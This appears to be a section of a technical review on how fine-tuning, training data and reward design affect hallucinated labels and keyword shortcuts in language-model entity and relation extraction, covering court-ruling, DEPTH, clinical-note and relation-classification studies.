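The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. During fine-tuning, a model could learn to assign B to names it already associates with people. It could then label "Havel" B from memory, regardless of the sentence. Swapping the names would test this directly. One of LLaMA's errors also suggests that remembered associations still matter. The model labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, although the dataset's rules put adjectives formed from place names under "miscellaneous".

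### Court rulings without the answer

Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, tested null instances directly. They used Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents, from which insurers want the percentage of disability and the compensation awarded. A search program picks the passages most likely to contain these figures, and a language model then extracts them. The search missed the right passage in 17% to 19% of cases, so the model often received text without the answer.

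The researchers collected passages that lacked the requested item and tested each model on them before and after fine-tuning. Training improved LLaMA-2 7B by 47.78 percentage points and LLaMA-2 70B by 7.78. The larger model had less to gain because it seldom hallucinated without training. Both figures are consistent with a test of 90 passages, in which training would have corrected 43 of the small model's answers and 7 of the large model's.

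These models date from 2023. LLaMA-3 8B, from 2024, reached 76.6% accuracy on the whole task without fine-tuning, close to the 79.4% of the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 70B. When the right passage was supplied, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-3's accuracy by only 2.7 points. Better general training may have achieved some of what fine-tuning did for the older models. But it can't be relied on to do so, since Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, also from 2024, assigned a relation to nearly every null pair in SciERC.

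Vargas and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations by flagging any answer that contained a token to which the model had assigned a low probability. No threshold separated right answers from wrong ones, because the model sometimes assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

### What the training examples teach

Training can also encourage hallucination. The first training set for the court rulings had 1,120 examples, and some gave the correct figure from the full ruling even though the passage shown to the model did not contain it. Such examples teach the model to supply figures that are not in the passage. Vargas and colleagues removed these examples, which left 861, and accuracy rose by 9.4 points. They could instead have kept the passages and labelled them as empty, which would have given the models practice with null instances.

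*Kastor* deals with the same problem on a larger scale. Its training data pair the opening text of Wikipedia articles with facts about the same people from DBpedia, a public database. The text often leaves out facts that are in the database. Only 35% of the aliases in DBpedia appeared in the matching text. The researchers removed unsupported facts before training. They also stopped requiring every training text to include a core set of facts, such as a birth year, because a model trained only on complete texts might invent missing values.

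Many models fine-tuned for named entity recognition learn to write only the names and their types. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to write out the ordinary words as well, in *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*. They tested this on Flan-T5-large, a Google model with 780 million parameters, using subjects it had not been trained on.

| What the model learned to write | F1 | Names given the wrong type |
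|---|---|---|
| Names only | 59.0% | 16.7% |
| Names and one word on either side | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| The whole sentence, with names marked | 61.0% | 14.9% |
| The whole sentence, with a tag on every word | 61.8% | 14.4% |

The gain of 2.8 points is modest, and most of it came from choosing the right type. The researchers measured missed names, wrong types and wrong boundaries, but not how often the model marked text that was not a name, so the gain doesn't show that the model made that error less often.

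The prompts in their full system also list entity types that do not occur in the sentence. This is closer to training with null instances, because the model has to learn to leave a permitted type unused.

### DEPTH

*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, the source of the SciERC measurement, also proposes a remedy called DEPTH. It has three steps:

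1. A grammar program finds the shortest chain of words that links the two entities, such as "methodology → improve → accuracy". The language model then cuts the sentence down to match, for example "This paper proposes a new methodology to improve accuracy."
2. The model labels the pair. Beforehand, the researchers train it with reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scores its answers.
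3. The model reviews all the relations proposed for the sentence together and confirms, corrects or adds to them.

The second step is meant to keep the reward model from learning shortcuts. A standard reward model receives the full prompt and answer, so it may learn to reward irrelevant features such as length. DEPTH's reward model receives only the task, the shortened sentence, the two entities, a description of the link between them, the permitted relations and the chosen label, without the demonstrations or the language model's explanation.

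The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on eight datasets.

| Method | Hallucination rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no training | 80.7% | 37.8% |
| Longer prompt with 10 demonstrations | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.5% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 23.1% | 76.6% |
| DEPTH | 7.9% | 85.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave uneven results. Compared with the longer prompt, it lowered the rate on TACRED from 28.7% to 13.4% but raised it on FOBIE, the biology dataset, from 52.9% to 62.5%. The results also seem to depend heavily on model size. On SciERC, the rate after fine-tuning was 56.8% for the 14B model but 10.8% for the 72B version, almost the same as with standard reinforcement learning (10.6%).

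The researchers then removed one part of DEPTH at a time and tested the 14B model on SciERC:

| Version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Full DEPTH | 12.6% |
| Without the final review | 15.1% |
| Without the grammatical analysis and shortening | 21.9% |
| With a standard reward model | 31.4% |

The restricted reward model made the largest difference. The version without it had the same over-labelling rate as standard reinforcement learning with no shortening or review. On this dataset, shortening and review therefore seem to have reduced over-labelling only when combined with the restricted reward model.

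DEPTH did not give language models a clear advantage over encoders. TriMF, an encoder-based system from 2021, had a hallucination rate of 6.2% on SciERC, about half that of the 14B model with DEPTH. The 72B model with DEPTH had a slightly lower rate than TriMF, at 5.5%. Another encoder-based system, PL-Marker, had a rate of 22.5%, so models that don't generate text can over-label too.

If 90.2% of pairs are null, as listed for SciERC, the 14B model's rate of 12.6% would still add about 114 false relations per 1,000 pairs, more than the 98 real ones. Training also takes a lot of computing time. The reinforcement learning took an average of 4.5 days per dataset on eight specialised processors.

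### Does keyword overfocus survive training?

DEPTH's reward model preferred the correct answer in 98.9% of test comparisons, and the researchers argue that this would be impossible if the model relied on spurious cues. But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. A shortcut that works in one part of a dataset usually works in the rest, so high accuracy doesn't rule out that the model used one.

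*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. Models read the social history in hospital notes and labelled the patient's drug use as current, past or none. The study tested whether a record of drinking or smoking led models to report drug use that the notes did not support. The table gives the share of notes with no recorded drug use in which each model reported drug use. Both models date from 2024.

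| Notes | Llama 3.1 8B, no training | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient drinks or used to | 73.1% | 32.4% | 33.8% |
| No recorded drinking | 37.4% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Patient smokes or used to | 74.1% | 36.4% | 25.9% |
| No recorded smoking | 33.7% | 7.3% | 10.7% |

Fine-tuning more than halved the false labels in every group, but it reduced the influence of drinking and smoking less than it reduced over-labelling. Before training, the model was about twice as likely to falsely report drug use for patients who drank as for those who didn't. After training, it was 2.7 times as likely. For smoking, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 5. The gap in false-label rates still shrank, from 36 to 20 percentage points for drinking and from 40 to 29 for smoking.

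Notes about patients who drink may also differ in other ways, so the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol. The fine-tuned model's false-label rate then fell from 32.4% to 26.9%, closing about a quarter of the gap. This estimate is imprecise because the percentages imply a drop of only eight false labels, from 47 to 39 in 145 notes. It may also be too low, because more than half of these notes recorded smoking as well. The result is still evidence that keyword overfocus can persist after fine-tuning on the task.

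Without any training, the larger model did about as well when prompted to reason step by step. A warning not to infer one habit from another helped somewhat less, and the rate for patients who drank was 40.7%.

### Shortcuts learned from the training data

Fine-tuning can also create shortcuts. In the study of attention heads, planting actors' names in 0.3% of the training reviews made GPT-2 depend on those names. Encoder models are normally fine-tuned but still show entity bias. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT used 9 of the 10 surface patterns they tested in its training data.

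To weaken these shortcuts, they also selected training examples so that each pattern on their list appeared equally often with every label, then retrained only the model's last layer. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points on HANS, which tests whether models assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words. The shortcuts therefore depended partly on the mix of training examples, which a developer can change.

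Skills learned through reinforcement learning may transfer better than those learned through ordinary fine-tuning. *R1-RE* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify relations, ordinary fine-tuning and rewarding correct answers after written-out reasoning. It used SemEval and a private dataset about mental illness, and tested each trained model on both.

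| Training | Same dataset as training | The other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% and 38.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.4% and 90.4% | 49.8% and 51.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.8% and 88.1% | 65.8% and 66.5% |

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for models trained on SemEval and the second for models trained on the other dataset. The untrained model's scores come from the same tests as the scores beside them. Dai and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning mainly promotes memorisation. Memorisation can't be the only effect, because the fine-tuned models gained 13 to 15 points on a dataset they had not seen, although some of this gain may come from learning the answer format. Dai and colleagues didn't measure over-labelling or swap any keywords, so their study is indirect evidence about both failures.

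In *The Answer Lies Within*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed rewards with misleading words in mind. Their models decide whether two sentences express the same relation. In one example, the first sentence gives another name for a person called Gadahn, and the second says that the company Arcandor "was known as Karstadt in 2000". A language model answered that the relation was the same because both sentences contain "known as", but the gold annotation for the second sentence was "no relation".

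During training, a "yes" earns 3 points if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. A "no" earns or loses 1 point. If *p* is the probability that the relations match, the expected scores are:

- "yes": 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3
- "no": (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

"Yes" has the higher expected score only when *p* is above 50%, the same threshold as under ordinary accuracy scoring. The heavy penalty for a false "yes" doesn't make the model more cautious, because the reward for a correct "yes" is equally large.

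A correct answer also earns a bonus if the explanation contains phrases associated with the relation, such as "enroll" for a school that someone attended. With this training, the F1 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a news dataset rose from 24.65% to 48.11%. But "known as" is a phrase associated with alternative names, so the bonus could strengthen the cue that misled the model in the Arcandor example. To check this, researchers would have to test the trained model on sentences that contain such a phrase but state a different relation or none.
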